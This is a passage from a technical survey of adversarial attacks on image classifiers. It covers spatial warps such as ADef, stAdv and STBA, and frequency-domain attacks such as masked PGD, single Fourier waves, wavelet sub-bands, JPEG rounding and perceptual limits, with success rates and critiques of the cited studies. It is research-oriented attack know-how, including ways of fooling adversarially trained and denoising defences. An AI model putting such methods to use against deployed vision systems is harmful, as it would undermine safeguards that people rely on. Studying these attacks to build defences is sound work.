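For example, suppose the correct class leads a rival by 0.6. The rival gains 3 for each pixel-width that pixel A moves and 4 for each that pixel B moves, and no other pixel matters. The formula moves A by 0.072 and B by 0.096 pixel-widths, which gives the rival 0.216 + 0.384 = 0.6. ADef smooths these displacements with a Gaussian filter, rescales them so that they should still close the gap, warps the picture and checks the label. If the label hasn't changed, ADef computes new displacements from the warped picture.

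Alaifari and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it changed the label and moved no pixel by more than 3 pixels. ADef succeeded on 98.94% of the ImageNet pictures that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly and 99.78% of those ResNet-101 had. It needed about four rounds on average, and the largest displacement in a picture averaged about 0.6 pixels. The largest change in a pixel value averaged about 50/255, roughly six times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, which is consistent with the edge calculation.

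Smoother warps fooled the classifier less often. ADef fooled Inception-v3 on 99.12% of pictures without smoothing, but on 67.54% with a smoothing filter whose standard deviation was 8 pixels. With that filter, the largest displacement in successful attacks averaged 1.17 pixels. A very smooth warp has to move neighbouring edges together, so the attacker can't choose the best direction for each one. Part of the drop comes from the 3-pixel limit on displacement, which Alaifari and colleagues consider strict for smooth warps because these can move content further without looking distorted.

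### Can people see the warps?

Xiao and colleagues used 600 images from a set similar to ImageNet to test how natural their warped pictures look. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw an original and its warped version side by side for two seconds, then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic one. Across 2,740 judgements, the 93 participants chose the warped picture 47.01% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the warping were undetectable.

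The three-point shortfall is small but probably real. If the judgements were independent, chance alone would produce a share below 48.1% in only about one in 40 such studies. More importantly, participants judged which picture looked more realistic, not whether the two pictures differed.

In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021) showed 77 people pairs of images made from ten pictures and asked whether the picture on the right was the same as the one on the left or slightly distorted. There was no time limit. People answered "the same" for 87.01% of identical pairs but only 50.51% of pairs with a stAdv picture. The two studies are compatible because a warped picture can look natural on its own and still differ visibly from the original when a person has time to compare them.

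An adversarial example must still look like its original class to a person, but neither study asked people to name the objects. Movements of about half a pixel in a photograph are unlikely to change what a person sees. The risk is greater on MNIST, where ADef's largest displacement averaged more than one pixel in an image 28 pixels wide. Alaifari and colleagues noticed that some altered digits had taken on features of the target class. For example, the top of one 4 had curved slightly towards the shape of a 9.

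Aydin and colleagues made the warp harder to see by separating a picture into one brightness channel and two colour channels and warping only the colour channels. The outlines in the brightness channel stay in place, which helps because people notice distortions in brightness more easily than in colour. Without a smoothness penalty, the attack fooled a CIFAR-10 ResNet50 on 98.1% of pictures, compared with 97.3% for stAdv. In the study with 77 people, participants answered "the same" for its pictures 77.53% of the time.

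The colour attack works by moving colour edges, so Aydin and colleagues left out the 1,467 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures that had too little colour. Converting every input to grey should remove almost all of the attack's effect, because the attack leaves the brightness channel intact. But this defence lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures from 93.7% to 86.3%.

### One warp for every picture

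A warp can also work without being fitted to each picture. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, trained a network to produce one flow field and one noise pattern for a whole dataset. Training raises the classifier's loss over many pictures and keeps the displacements of neighbouring pixels similar, typically differing by no more than about 0.1 pixels. The attacker applies the same field and noise to every new picture without further computation.

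The combination fooled VGG19 on 99.24% of ImageNet pictures, but noise alone of the same size, 0.04 per pixel value, fooled it on 94.80%. Across the seven networks that Zhang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, adding the flow field raised the success rate by 1 to 7 percentage points. The edge calculation suggests a possible reason for this small gain. A universal field can't follow the edges of each picture, so many of its displacements fall on flat areas or run along edges.

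### Do networks trained against pixel changes resist warps?

Xiao and colleagues tested stAdv on networks with three kinds of adversarial training. One kind uses FGSM examples and another uses PGD examples. Ensemble training also uses examples made on other networks. The table gives their attack success rates on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Training | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
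| ResNet32 | FGSM | 13.10% | 11.9% | 43.36% |
| ResNet32 | Ensemble | 10.00% | 10.3% | 36.89% |
| ResNet32 | PGD | 22.8% | 21.4% | 49.19% |
| Wide ResNet34 | FGSM | 5.04% | 7.61% | 31.66% |
| Wide ResNet34 | Ensemble | 4.65% | 8.43% | 29.56% |
| Wide ResNet34 | PGD | 14.9% | 13.90% | 31.6% |

These are transfer results. Xiao and colleagues write that they generated the examples "in the white-box setting", but they had full access only to the plain ResNet32 and wide ResNet34, and then tested the finished examples on the adversarially trained networks. The 49.19% therefore measures how often a warp made for an ordinary network also fools a defended one. An attacker with access to the defended network could do better with any of the three methods, just as white-box attacks fooled Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network more often than transferred examples did.

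The budgets also favour stAdv. FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack had to keep every pixel change within 8/255, the same limit used to train the defended networks. stAdv had no such limit, and moving a strong edge by a tenth of a pixel can change pixel values by more than that. So the table supports only the conclusion that, when the attacker can't adapt to the defence, warps fool networks trained against small pixel changes more often than small pixel changes do. It doesn't show that warps are harder to defend against in general.

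Another test in the same paper shows how much an attacker can gain by adapting to a defence, in this case a simple one that replaces each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 square around it. On stAdv examples made without accounting for this defence, it restored accuracy to 45% and 50% on the two CIFAR-10 networks. When Xiao and colleagues added the averaging step to the network under attack and ran stAdv again, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

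Direct attacks on adversarially trained networks give conflicting results. Aydin and colleagues attacked a PGD-trained ResNet50. Their own version of stAdv fooled it 27% of the time and the Carlini-Wagner attack 68%, the reverse of the order in Xiao and colleagues' table. They describe the test as an L-infinity setting with a budget of 8/255. If that limit also applied to stAdv, the edge in the earlier example could have moved by only a twentieth of a pixel, which would explain the low rate.

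On MNIST, ADef fooled two PGD-trained networks on only 6.67% and 20.35% of pictures. Training the same two networks on ADef's own warps protected them less: ADef then fooled them on 54.16% and 45.07%. PGD training may protect against small warps on MNIST, or ADef's short steps may often get stuck on PGD-trained networks. The second explanation is plausible because Engstrom and colleagues' PGD-trained MNIST network resisted pixel changes well but still failed under rotations and shifts.

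STBA, an attack by Liu, Lam and colleagues (2024) that needs only the model's output scores, was far more successful on defended networks. It first blurs the picture and subtracts the blurred version, which leaves mostly edges and fine texture. It then warps only this remainder and adds the blurred version back. For example, with blur weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, a row of pixels with values 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 leaves a remainder of 0, 0, −0.15, 0.15, 0, 0. Sampling the remainder 0.1 pixels further right changes the third pixel by 0.03, half as much as warping the whole row would. Warping only the remainder also leaves areas without detail unchanged.

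STBA searches for the flow field without gradients. It repeatedly draws a batch of random fields around its current best guess, sends the warped pictures to the model and moves the guess towards the fields that worked best. It also gradually raises the limit on displacement, so pictures that take more steps to attack can be warped more.

With 10,000 queries per picture, STBA fooled four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks on 93% to 98% of pictures, compared with 21% to 34% for Square Attack. Even with 1,000 queries, STBA reached 62% to 80%. However, the attacks had different limits: Square Attack had to keep each pixel change within 0.05, while STBA was limited in how far it could move pixels. The gap therefore shows that training against pixel changes leaves a network vulnerable to warps, but it doesn't show that STBA searches more efficiently.

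*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) also reports that adversarial training protects poorly against kinds of attack it did not include. The paper's first example is a CIFAR-10 network trained against L2 attacks and then tested on stAdv. Further training on stAdv alone made the network less robust to L2 attacks.

Dai and colleagues give stAdv a budget of 0.05 in that test and attribute it to the original paper. But in Xiao and colleagues' original experiments, 0.05 is the weight λ of the smoothness penalty, and the displacements have no limit. Success rates from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

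Xie, He and Fang (2026) include stAdv in *TaFD*, a study of training against several kinds of attack at once. Like Dai and colleagues, they use fairly small networks and pictures from standard research sets, so neither study shows how large pretrained models such as CLIP or DINOv2 respond to a warp chosen to fool them. Xie and colleagues also compared the changes that five attacks make to CIFAR-100 pictures. In a two-dimensional plot based on pixel values, the changes from most attacks overlapped, but in a plot based on spatial frequencies, each attack, including stAdv, formed its own cluster.

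## How can an attack work through an image's frequencies?

An attacker can change only selected waves in an image, add the same wave to every image, or store the waves less precisely so that detail disappears. Some of these attacks keep the change to every pixel within a common limit such as 8/255. Others instead limit the change to each DCT weight, sometimes using measurements of what people can see.

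### Masking the gradient

The gradient that PGD follows usually contains waves of many frequencies. To keep the attack within one frequency band, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, mask the DCT weights of the change δ:

$$\text{FreqMask}(\delta) = \text{IDCT}\big(M \odot \text{DCT}(\delta)\big)$$

where M is a grid of ones and zeros, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and IDCT is the inverse transform. They compute the loss at x + FreqMask(δ), and the chain rule then applies the same mask to the gradient.

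For a row of four pixels, the DCT patterns from slowest to fastest are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65), (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) and (0.27, −0.65, 0.65, −0.27). Suppose the gradient is (2, 0, 0, −2). Its weights on the four patterns are 0, 2.61, 0 and 1.08. An attacker who keeps only the two slowest patterns is left with 2.61 times the second pattern, or (1.71, 0.71, −0.71, −1.71), which falls smoothly from left to right.

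FGSM and the L-infinity version of PGD then take the sign of each entry, which gives (1, 1, −1, −1). This turns the smooth slope into a sudden step, which contains fast waves. The step's DCT weights are 0, 1.85, 0 and −0.77, so about 15% of its energy is in the fastest pattern, which the mask had removed.

Masking again after taking the sign gives (1.21, 0.50, −0.50, −1.21). This change contains no fast waves, but the outer pixels exceed the limit of 1. Clipping them to 1 brings back a little of the fastest pattern. Shrinking the whole change by 17% keeps it within the limit without adding fast waves, but the inner pixels then use only 41% of their budget. An attacker who keeps strictly to a frequency band therefore usually leaves part of an L-infinity budget unused.

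Sharma and colleagues applied their masks both during and after the search for a harmful change. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures of 299 by 299 pixels with a version of PGD that averages the gradient over past steps. They limited the change to 16/255 for untargeted attacks and 32/255 for targeted ones. One setting kept 128 by 128 of the DCT weights, or 18.3%.

Any mask leaves the attacker with fewer numbers to choose, which could by itself make the search easier. To separate this effect from the effect of frequency, Sharma and colleagues also tested masks that kept the same number of randomly chosen patterns. The low-frequency mask always did better than the random one. On NASNet, an ordinary ImageNet network, it was less successful than the unmasked attack, but on an adversarially trained network it helped in untargeted attacks limited to one step and targeted attacks limited to ten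 steps. This makes sense in a white-box attack. A mask can help a short search find a harmful change sooner, but because it only removes options, an unmasked search with enough steps can find the same change.

### Smoothing the step to the boundary

A blur can replace the sharp cut-off of a mask, since it weakens fast waves more than slow ones. Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, in *SmoothFool*, add a blur to DeepFool's steps towards the decision boundary. Let w be the direction in which a rival class gains fastest on the correct one, and s the lead that the rival has to overcome. SmoothFool blurs w to get w̃ and steps along that instead:

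$$r = \frac{s}{w^\top \tilde{w}}\,\tilde{w}$$

For example, let w be (3, −1, 3, −1) and s be 0.2. DeepFool's step is (0.03, −0.01, 0.03, −0.01), with an L2 size of 0.045. On a row that wraps around, a blur with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ turns w into (1, 1, 1, 1), and the smooth step is (0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05), with an L2 size of 0.1. Both steps close the gap, but the smooth one is more than twice as long because most of w is a fast wave.

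Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, but clipping each pixel separately would put sharp edges back into the change. SmoothFool instead marks the out-of-range pixels, blurs the marks with the same filter and subtracts a multiple of the result from the change. It repeats this until every pixel is valid.

SmoothFool was tested against two networks on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Using a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, it fooled them on more than 99.9% of the pictures they had labelled correctly. SmoothFool sets no fixed limit on the size of its changes, so their size matters as much as its success rate. Dabouei and colleagues write that the changes are only 1.8 times as large as DeepFool's, but in their results the ratio is about 2 on ImageNet and 8 on CIFAR-10.

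The attack still fooled both networks on at least half of the CIFAR-10 pictures when the blur was much stronger, with a standard deviation of 32.8 pixels, about the width of the picture. At that strength, the attack does little more than add a constant to each colour channel.

### One wave for every picture

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, add a single Fourier wave to every picture. Up to scaling, their change to an N by N picture is

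$$\delta_{m,n} = \varepsilon\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(km+ln)}{N} + \frac{\pi}{4}\right)$$

in all three colour channels, with pixel values kept between 0 and 1. The attacker chooses only the two frequencies k and l. The change stays within an L-infinity budget of ε.

They expected this to work because convolutions treat every position alike. If the picture wraps around at its edges, a convolution can strengthen, weaken or shift a wave but doesn't otherwise change it. The filter from the earlier example, which subtracts from each pixel the one to its left, turns (1, −1, 1, −1) into (2, −2, 2, −2), and a second layer with the same filter doubles it again. A change to one pixel, (1, 0, 0, 0), becomes (1, −1, 0, 0) and then (1, −2, 1, 0). Its L2 size grows by a factor of about 2.4 over the two layers, while the wave's grows by a factor of 4.

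Tsuzuku and Sato prove that in a network of only stride-1 convolutions, the change the network magnifies most can always be a single wave, with its own strength and phase in each colour channel. Normalisation layers and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, don't alter this. With a longer stride, aliasing makes some waves indistinguishable, so the most magnified change may be a sum of a few waves.

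The proof leaves out non-linear functions such as ReLU, and real networks usually pad the edges instead of wrapping them around. It also doesn't identify the most harmful frequency or show that a large disturbance inside the network will change the label. The proof is therefore a good reason to search for harmful waves, but the evidence that they fool real networks comes from experiments.

In those experiments, changing one pixel by the full brightness range almost never changed a label, while some waves changed most labels. A network with two fully connected layers and no convolutions showed no comparable weakness on most datasets. This supports the explanation, although that network also differed from the others in other ways.

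The attacker chooses a wave by trying different frequencies on a batch of pictures and keeping the one that changes the most labels, which requires only the labels the network outputs. In their main test, Tsuzuku and Sato used one wave for all pictures and all four ImageNet networks. They compared it with random noise and with the existing universal pattern that worked best on each network. Other researchers had computed those patterns by optimising all the pixel values.

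Share of ImageNet pictures whose label changed:

| Change added to every picture | Budget | GoogLeNet | ResNet50 | VGG16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 10/255 | 8.2% | 8.5% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| One wave | 10/255 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 49.7% | 36.8% |
| Sign of the wave | 10/255 | 44.1% | 40.1% | 53.3% | 39.5% |
| Optimised universal pattern | 10/255 | 45.5% | 49.7% | 64.8% | 56.0% |
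| One wave | 20/255 | 62.3% | 68.5% | 76.3% | 63.5% |
| Sign of the wave | 20/255 | 74.1% | 66.9% | 79.0% | 62.5% |

These figures count every changed label, including labels that were already wrong. Even so, one wave changed about four times as many labels as random noise at 10/255, and its rate was only 11 to 19 percentage points below that of patterns computed for each network.

Taking the sign of the wave produces stripes that change every pixel by the maximum allowed amount. About a fifth of their energy is at other frequencies, but the component at the original frequency is also about 27% stronger than the original wave. With a limit of 10/255, the stripes changed more labels than the wave did in all four networks, but at 20/255 they changed slightly fewer in two of them. Energy at other frequencies therefore need not weaken an attack, but it makes it harder to tell which frequency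 caused the errors.

With a wave chosen separately for each network, the attack changed 51% to 82% of labels on CIFAR-10 at 10/255. On MNIST it changed fewer than 1% for three of four networks, even at 30/255. Tsuzuku and Sato suspect that MNIST is simple enough for networks to learn features that one wave hardly disturbs.

### Changing wavelet sub-bands

A Fourier wave covers the whole picture, whereas a wavelet describes detail at one place. The simplest wavelet, the Haar, replaces each pair of pixels with their average and half their difference, up to scaling. For example, the row (4, 4, 5, 3) has averages 4 and 4 and half-differences 0 and 1. Raising the second half-difference to 2 changes only the last two pixels, giving (4, 4, 6, 2).

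Applied across and down a picture, this gives four sub-bands, each with a quarter as many values as the picture. One holds the local averages, and the others hold horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. Anshumaan, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *WaveTransform*, attack chosen sub-bands as follows:

1. Add random noise within the pixel budget to the picture.
2. Split the picture into its sub-bands.
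3. Change each value in the chosen sub-bands by 0.05, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Recombine the sub-bands and clip every pixel to the budget of 8/255.
5. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, repeat from the second step.

The attack runs for up to 20 steps from each of 20 random starts. It takes the sign of the gradient within the chosen sub-bands before transforming back to pixels, so taking the sign adds no energy to the other sub-bands. However, the random noise at the start affects all four sub-bands, and clipping each pixel separately can spread the changes further, so an attack on one sub-band isn't completely confined to it.

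On CIFAR-10, WaveTransform reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 94.38% to 3.11% by changing only the sub-band of averages, to 1.03% by changing the three sub-bands of detail, and to 0.16% by changing all four. On ImageNet, changing all four reduced another ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.13% to 0.05%. PGD reduced accuracy slightly further, to 0.06% on CIFAR-10 and 0.01% on ImageNet. WaveTransform lets an attacker control which frequencies and locations to change, but it has the same pixel budget as PGD, so it can't reach any image that PGD couldn't.

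The attack was much less effective on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes, where a small network's accuracy fell from 87.88% to 58.36%. Anshumaan and colleagues attribute this to the images' lack of texture and shape, but the network was also much shallower than the others.

### Removing detail by coarser rounding

JPEG compression makes files smaller by rounding DCT weights. It splits the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, computes 64 weights for each block, one per pattern, and rounds each weight to a multiple of a step size. A table gives the step size for each pattern. *AdvDrop* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) keeps this procedure but chooses the step sizes to fool a classifier.

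Suppose four weights in a block are 37, 12, −7 and 4. A step size of 1 leaves them unchanged, while a step size of 10 turns them into 40, 10, −10 and 0. The last wave disappears and the remaining weights become less precise. The attack therefore discards information, but it doesn't weaken every wave, since the first and third weights grow in magnitude.

AdvDrop starts with every step size at 1 and adjusts the table to lower the probability of the correct class. Rounding gives no useful gradient, because a slight change in a step size usually leaves a weight at the same multiple or barely shifts it, and the jumps between multiples have no slope. Duan and colleagues replace the staircase of rounded values with a smooth curve made of tanh functions, which they make steeper during the attack until it almost matches real rounding.

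The budget limits how far a step size may rise above 1. It replaces the pixel norm but still limits pixel changes indirectly. Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, and by Parseval's theorem the root-mean-square change in a block's pixels is no larger than the largest change in its weights. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, a budget of 20 allows a root-mean-square change of about 10 brightness steps, and a budget of 100 allows about 50, though single pixels can change by more.

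On 2,000 ImageNet pictures that a ResNet50 had labelled correctly, AdvDrop changed the label of 98.55% with a budget of 20 and all of them with a budget of 100. When the attacker chose the wrong label in advance, the success rates were 97.20% and 99.95%. With the larger budget, the altered files were on average 36% smaller than the originals.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks* (2022) points out that attacks which only discard information can do little to make the network more confident in the wrong label. Additive attacks can do more because they can introduce features of the target class.

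### Limits based on what people can see

An L-infinity budget allows low-frequency and high-frequency waves to be equally strong, but people don't see them equally well. Sharma and colleagues found that low-frequency changes within 16/255 were visible, while changes of the same size that weren't restricted by frequency were not. Vision researchers have measured how strong a wave must be before people notice it, and an attacker can use these thresholds to set a separate limit for each DCT pattern.

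Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, compute the thresholds from an existing model of vision. For a wave of frequency f, the smallest visible difference in luminance is

$$\log_{10} T = \log_{10}\frac{T_{\min}}{r+(1-r)\cos^2\theta} + K\,(\log_{10} f - \log_{10} f_{\min})^2$$

The frequency f counts cycles per degree of the viewer's visual field, and θ depends on the wave's orientation. People are most sensitive at f_min, which is about 5.4 cycles per degree with Deng and Karam's settings. K is about 2.9, so a wave at four times or one quarter of f_min must be about 11 times stronger before people notice it. With r at 0.7, the threshold for a diagonal wave is up to 1.4 times as high as for a horizontal or vertical one.

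Deng and Karam let each DCT weight change by up to twice its threshold. In an 8 by 8 block, these limits range from 6.32 for a fairly slow pattern to 68.78 for the finest one. Used alone at its limit, the slow pattern changes a pixel by at most 1.5 brightness steps, and the finest by up to 16.5. Since many patterns can add up at the same pixel, the attack has no fixed limit on the pixel norm.

Deng and Karam's attack uses 10,000 ImageNet training images to learn one pattern for all pictures. It repeatedly takes DeepFool steps on these images, adds the steps together and reduces any DCT weight that exceeds its limit. They compared the result with the same method under an L-infinity budget of 10/255.

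Share of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures whose label changed:

| Network | Pixel limit of 10/255 | Visibility limits, middle and high frequencies | Visibility limits, all frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 84.8% | 90.1% | 93.5% |
| VGG19 | 86.6% | 90.3% | 94.5% |
| ResNet50 | 84.2% | 91.7% | 93.6% |
| ResNet152 | 77.0% | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.4% | 82.3% | 85.8% |
| Inception3 | 55.1% | 71.3% | 82.7% |

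The visibility limits raised the success rate for every network, but part of the gain may come from allowing larger changes overall. Deng and Karam judge the pattern with middle and high frequencies nearly invisible, and the one with all frequencies about as visible as the pixel-limited pattern. They base these judgments on example pictures and report no test with viewers.

The thresholds also depend on how people view the picture. Deng and Karam assume a viewing distance of 60 centimetres and a resolution of 31.5 pixels per centimetre. Doubling the picture's size on the screen halves every frequency in cycles per degree. According to the formula, this lowers the threshold for the finest pattern more than fivefold, so a change that was hard to see may become obvious when someone zooms in.

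Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, compute thresholds for each picture, because strong texture can hide changes that would stand out against a clear sky. They use the thresholds to scale the attack's steps:

$$X^{t+1} = X^t + \beta\, J \odot G^t$$

Here X holds the picture's DCT weights, J their visibility thresholds and G the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, while β sets the overall strength. A weight with a higher threshold can move further for the same gradient. The paper's stated aim is to keep every change below its threshold, but the algorithm never reduces a change that exceeds it, so J controls the relative sizes of the changes without capping them.

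Adversarial examples were made from 1,000 ImageNet pictures on an Inception-v3 network and tested on six other networks. Adding the DCT thresholds to FGSM gave an average success rate of 29.8%, compared with 27.8% for ordinary FGSM at 14/255. For the strongest of the three baseline attacks, the rate was 50.5% with the thresholds and 49.5% without them.

The pictures looked much better at these similar success rates. Ten volunteers saw each altered picture beside its original for two seconds and rated its quality from 1 to 5. With the thresholds, the average rating rose from 1.79 to 3.79 for FGSM and from 2.15 to 3.58 for the strongest baseline. The group was small, but a few unusual viewers are unlikely to account for gains of more than a point. A rating of 4 still meant slight visible distortion, so the thresholds made the changes less noticeable but did not hide them completely.

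## Which frequencies are networks most vulnerable to?

The frequencies at which a network is most vulnerable vary with its training data, architecture and training method. Standard convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 are most vulnerable at middle and high frequencies, whereas ImageNet networks are often more vulnerable at low and middle ones. Transformers tend to be more vulnerable than convolutional networks at low frequencies, and adversarially trained networks are often most vulnerable there. The common claim that adversarial changes are a high-frequency effect comes mostly from results on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, and partly from a measure that exaggerates high frequencies.

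### Why researchers suspected high frequencies

*High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) splits each picture into two parts. The low part keeps the Fourier waves within a radius r of zero frequency, and the high part keeps the rest. With r = 12 on a CIFAR-10 picture, the low part holds a little under half of the waves and looks almost the same as the original. For eight test pictures, a ResNet18 correctly labelled the original and the high part, in which a person can barely see anything, but mislabelled the low part. An attacker could therefore change high-frequency detail that the network uses and people overlook.

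Eight selected pictures show that this can happen, but not how often. The same paper also trained networks on only one part of each picture and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. Training on the low part with r = 12 gave 75.16% accuracy, and training on the high part gave 9.97%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. The low score doesn't show that fast waves carry no information, because the network had never seen the strong slow waves in ordinary pictures. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) applied the same filter to the training and test pictures. Their ImageNet networks reached about 50% accuracy using fine detail that is nearly invisible to people, and over 30% on pictures blurred into blobs of colour. Networks can use both kinds of information, so an attacker could target either.

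Wang, Wu and colleagues also argue that if removing the fast waves changes a network's label, the network can't be both accurate and robust on that picture. This is correct when the attacker's budget is large enough to remove the waves, because the blurred picture is then an adversarial example. But removing them can take a large budget. In the earlier row of pixels with an edge between 0.2 and 0.8, a blur with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ changes the pixels beside the edge by 0.15, or 38/255, nearly five times the usual limit.

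They then smoothed the first-layer filters of a trained network to make them respond less to high frequencies. If high frequencies were the main cause of the network's vulnerability, this should have made it much more accurate under attack. The strongest smoothing raised accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255) only from 0.3% to 8.6%, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 85.6% to 63.1%. An adversarially trained network reached 40.3% under the same attack. The smoothed filters still let some high frequencies through, so the test is imperfect, but it gives little support to the high-frequency explanation.

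### A measure that exaggerates high frequencies

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, looked at the changes that attacks make. They ran FGSM, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and a query-based attack called SimBA on 200 CIFAR-10 pictures and a VGG-19 network. For each DCT pattern, they computed the average relative change over N pictures:

$$\text{RCT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\text{DCT}(x'_i)-\text{DCT}(x_i)}{\text{DCT}(x_i)}\right|$$

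All four attacks had their largest values at middle and high frequencies, and the paper concludes that attackers target features at these frequencies. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) still repeats the claim.

Dividing by DCT(x) makes an attack that spreads its changes evenly over all frequencies look like a high-frequency attack, because natural pictures have large DCT weights at low frequencies and small ones at high frequencies. Suppose a picture has a weight of 10 on a slow pattern and 0.1 on a fast one, and an attack changes both by 0.1. The relative change is 1% for the slow pattern and 100% for the fast one. Averaging over pictures makes this worse, because a picture with a fast weight of 0.001 contributes a relative change of 10,000%.

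Wang, Yang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. They prove that the sum of the absolute pixel changes is at least as large as the change in the zero-frequency Fourier weight, and infer that changing low frequencies costs an attacker more. But the same bound holds at every frequency k. For a signal of d values,

$$|X_k - X'_k| = \left|\sum_{n=0}^{d-1}(x_n-x'_n)\,e^{-2\pi i kn/d}\right| \le \sum_{n=0}^{d-1}|x_n-x'_n|$$

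because each exponential has absolute value 1. The bound therefore gives an attacker no reason to prefer high frequencies. Under an L2 budget, Parseval's theorem makes changes of equal energy cost the same in every band.

Yin and colleagues ran the PGD attack on every test image and averaged the unnormalized Fourier amplitudes of the changes it made. For a standard network, the changes were spread evenly across frequencies. They were high-frequency only relative to natural images, whose energy is mostly at low frequencies.

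A perturbation whose energy is spread evenly across all frequencies still has most of its total energy in high frequencies, because there are more of them. In a CIFAR-10 image, only about 5% of the Fourier frequencies lie within a radius of 4 from zero frequency, so an evenly spread perturbation has about 95% of its energy outside that radius.

### Fourier heat maps

The way an attack's energy is split between frequency bands doesn't show which bands could fool the network. Suppose a score falls by 3 for each unit of a slow wave and by 4 for each unit of a fast one, both measured in L2. The best attack of size 1 puts 36% of its energy in the slow wave and 64% in the fast one, and lowers the score by 5. But if lowering the score by 2.5 is enough to change the label, either wave of size 1 works alone, so blocking the fast wave wouldn't protect the network.

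To measure sensitivity, Yin and colleagues add one wave at a time:

$$\tilde{X}_{k,l} = X + r\,v\,U_{k,l}$$

Here U_{k,l} is a Fourier wave with an L2 norm of 1, v is the size of the change, and r is chosen at random to be +1 or −1, separately for each colour channel. A Fourier heat map plots the error rate for each wave at the position (k, l), with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

On CIFAR-10, with v = 4 and 1,000 test pictures, the standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. A network trained on pictures with random Gaussian noise and an adversarially trained one were both much more robust than the standard network at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the very lowest. ImageNet networks gave similar maps for standard and noise training.

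Random noise limited to one frequency band, with an L2 norm of 8, produced the same pattern. The standard network had less than half the error rate of the other two networks on noise in the lowest band, but did far worse than both on high-frequency noise.

A heat map does not measure worst-case robustness. Its waves are large, with a root-mean-square change to CIFAR-10 pixel values of at least 18/255, more than twice the usual limit on the change to any single value. They are also chosen without using the network's gradient. An attacker can combine many waves and fit their phases to the picture, so a band that looks safe on the map may still be open to attack. Yin and colleagues expected that an attacker searching low frequencies would easily find errors in a standard network.

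Ordinary image damage shows the same trade-off. Fog and lower contrast mainly change slow waves, while noise contains much more high-frequency energy than natural pictures do. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five levels of severity for each kind of damage:

| Damage | Standard training | Noise training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.26% | 93.69% | 87.25% |
| Shot noise | 67.73% | 92.33% | 82.75% |
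| Gaussian blur | 72.73% | 79.07% | 82.13% |
| Fog | 89.97% | 71.94% | 72.63% |
| Lower contrast | 82.25% | 57.03% | 77.00% |

Frequency doesn't explain all of these results. Yin and colleagues trained another network on random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.29% to 46.26%. The waves are arranged differently in fog than in the noise, and this evidently affects accuracy.

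### Low-frequency attacks on defended ImageNet networks

If adversarial training mostly protects high frequencies, an attacker should do better with low ones. Sharma and colleagues tested this with the DCT masks described earlier, keeping the lowest, middle, highest or randomly chosen frequencies. Their main target was an ImageNet network trained partly on adversarial examples made using other networks. They also tested this network with each of the four best defences from a 2017 competition. These alter the picture before it reaches the network, using a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, several geometric transformations, or median smoothing.

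The low-frequency mask was the most successful of the four masks in every setting. It helped most when Sharma and colleagues made the examples on the adversarially trained network alone and then added one of the defences. In these tests, low-frequency changes fooled the network much more often than unmasked ones. The trained denoiser, which had won the competition, gave no extra protection against them, even when the attacker had to make the network give one particular wrong label.

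Defences that filter out fine detail may fail because they leave low-frequency adversarial changes almost intact. For example, a blur with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ removes a wave that alternates from pixel to pixel, but keeps 96% of the amplitude of a wave that repeats every 16 pixels.

Restricting changes to low frequencies gave no such advantage against undefended networks. Unmasked changes worked better on NASNet, and low-frequency changes transferred no better between undefended networks. Low-frequency attacks were about equally successful against defended and undefended networks, whereas unmasked attacks were much less successful against defended ones. Adversarial training had thus removed a weakness that low-frequency attacks don't rely on. The low-frequency changes were visible at 16/255, although a person would still give the picture the same label.

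Sharma and colleagues leave open whether robustness to low-frequency perturbations is inherently hard to achieve or whether the attacks used in training rarely explore those frequencies. *Frame the adversary* (2026) also reports that attacks restricted to structured transform domains can be highly effective against adversarially trained networks.

### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet give different answers

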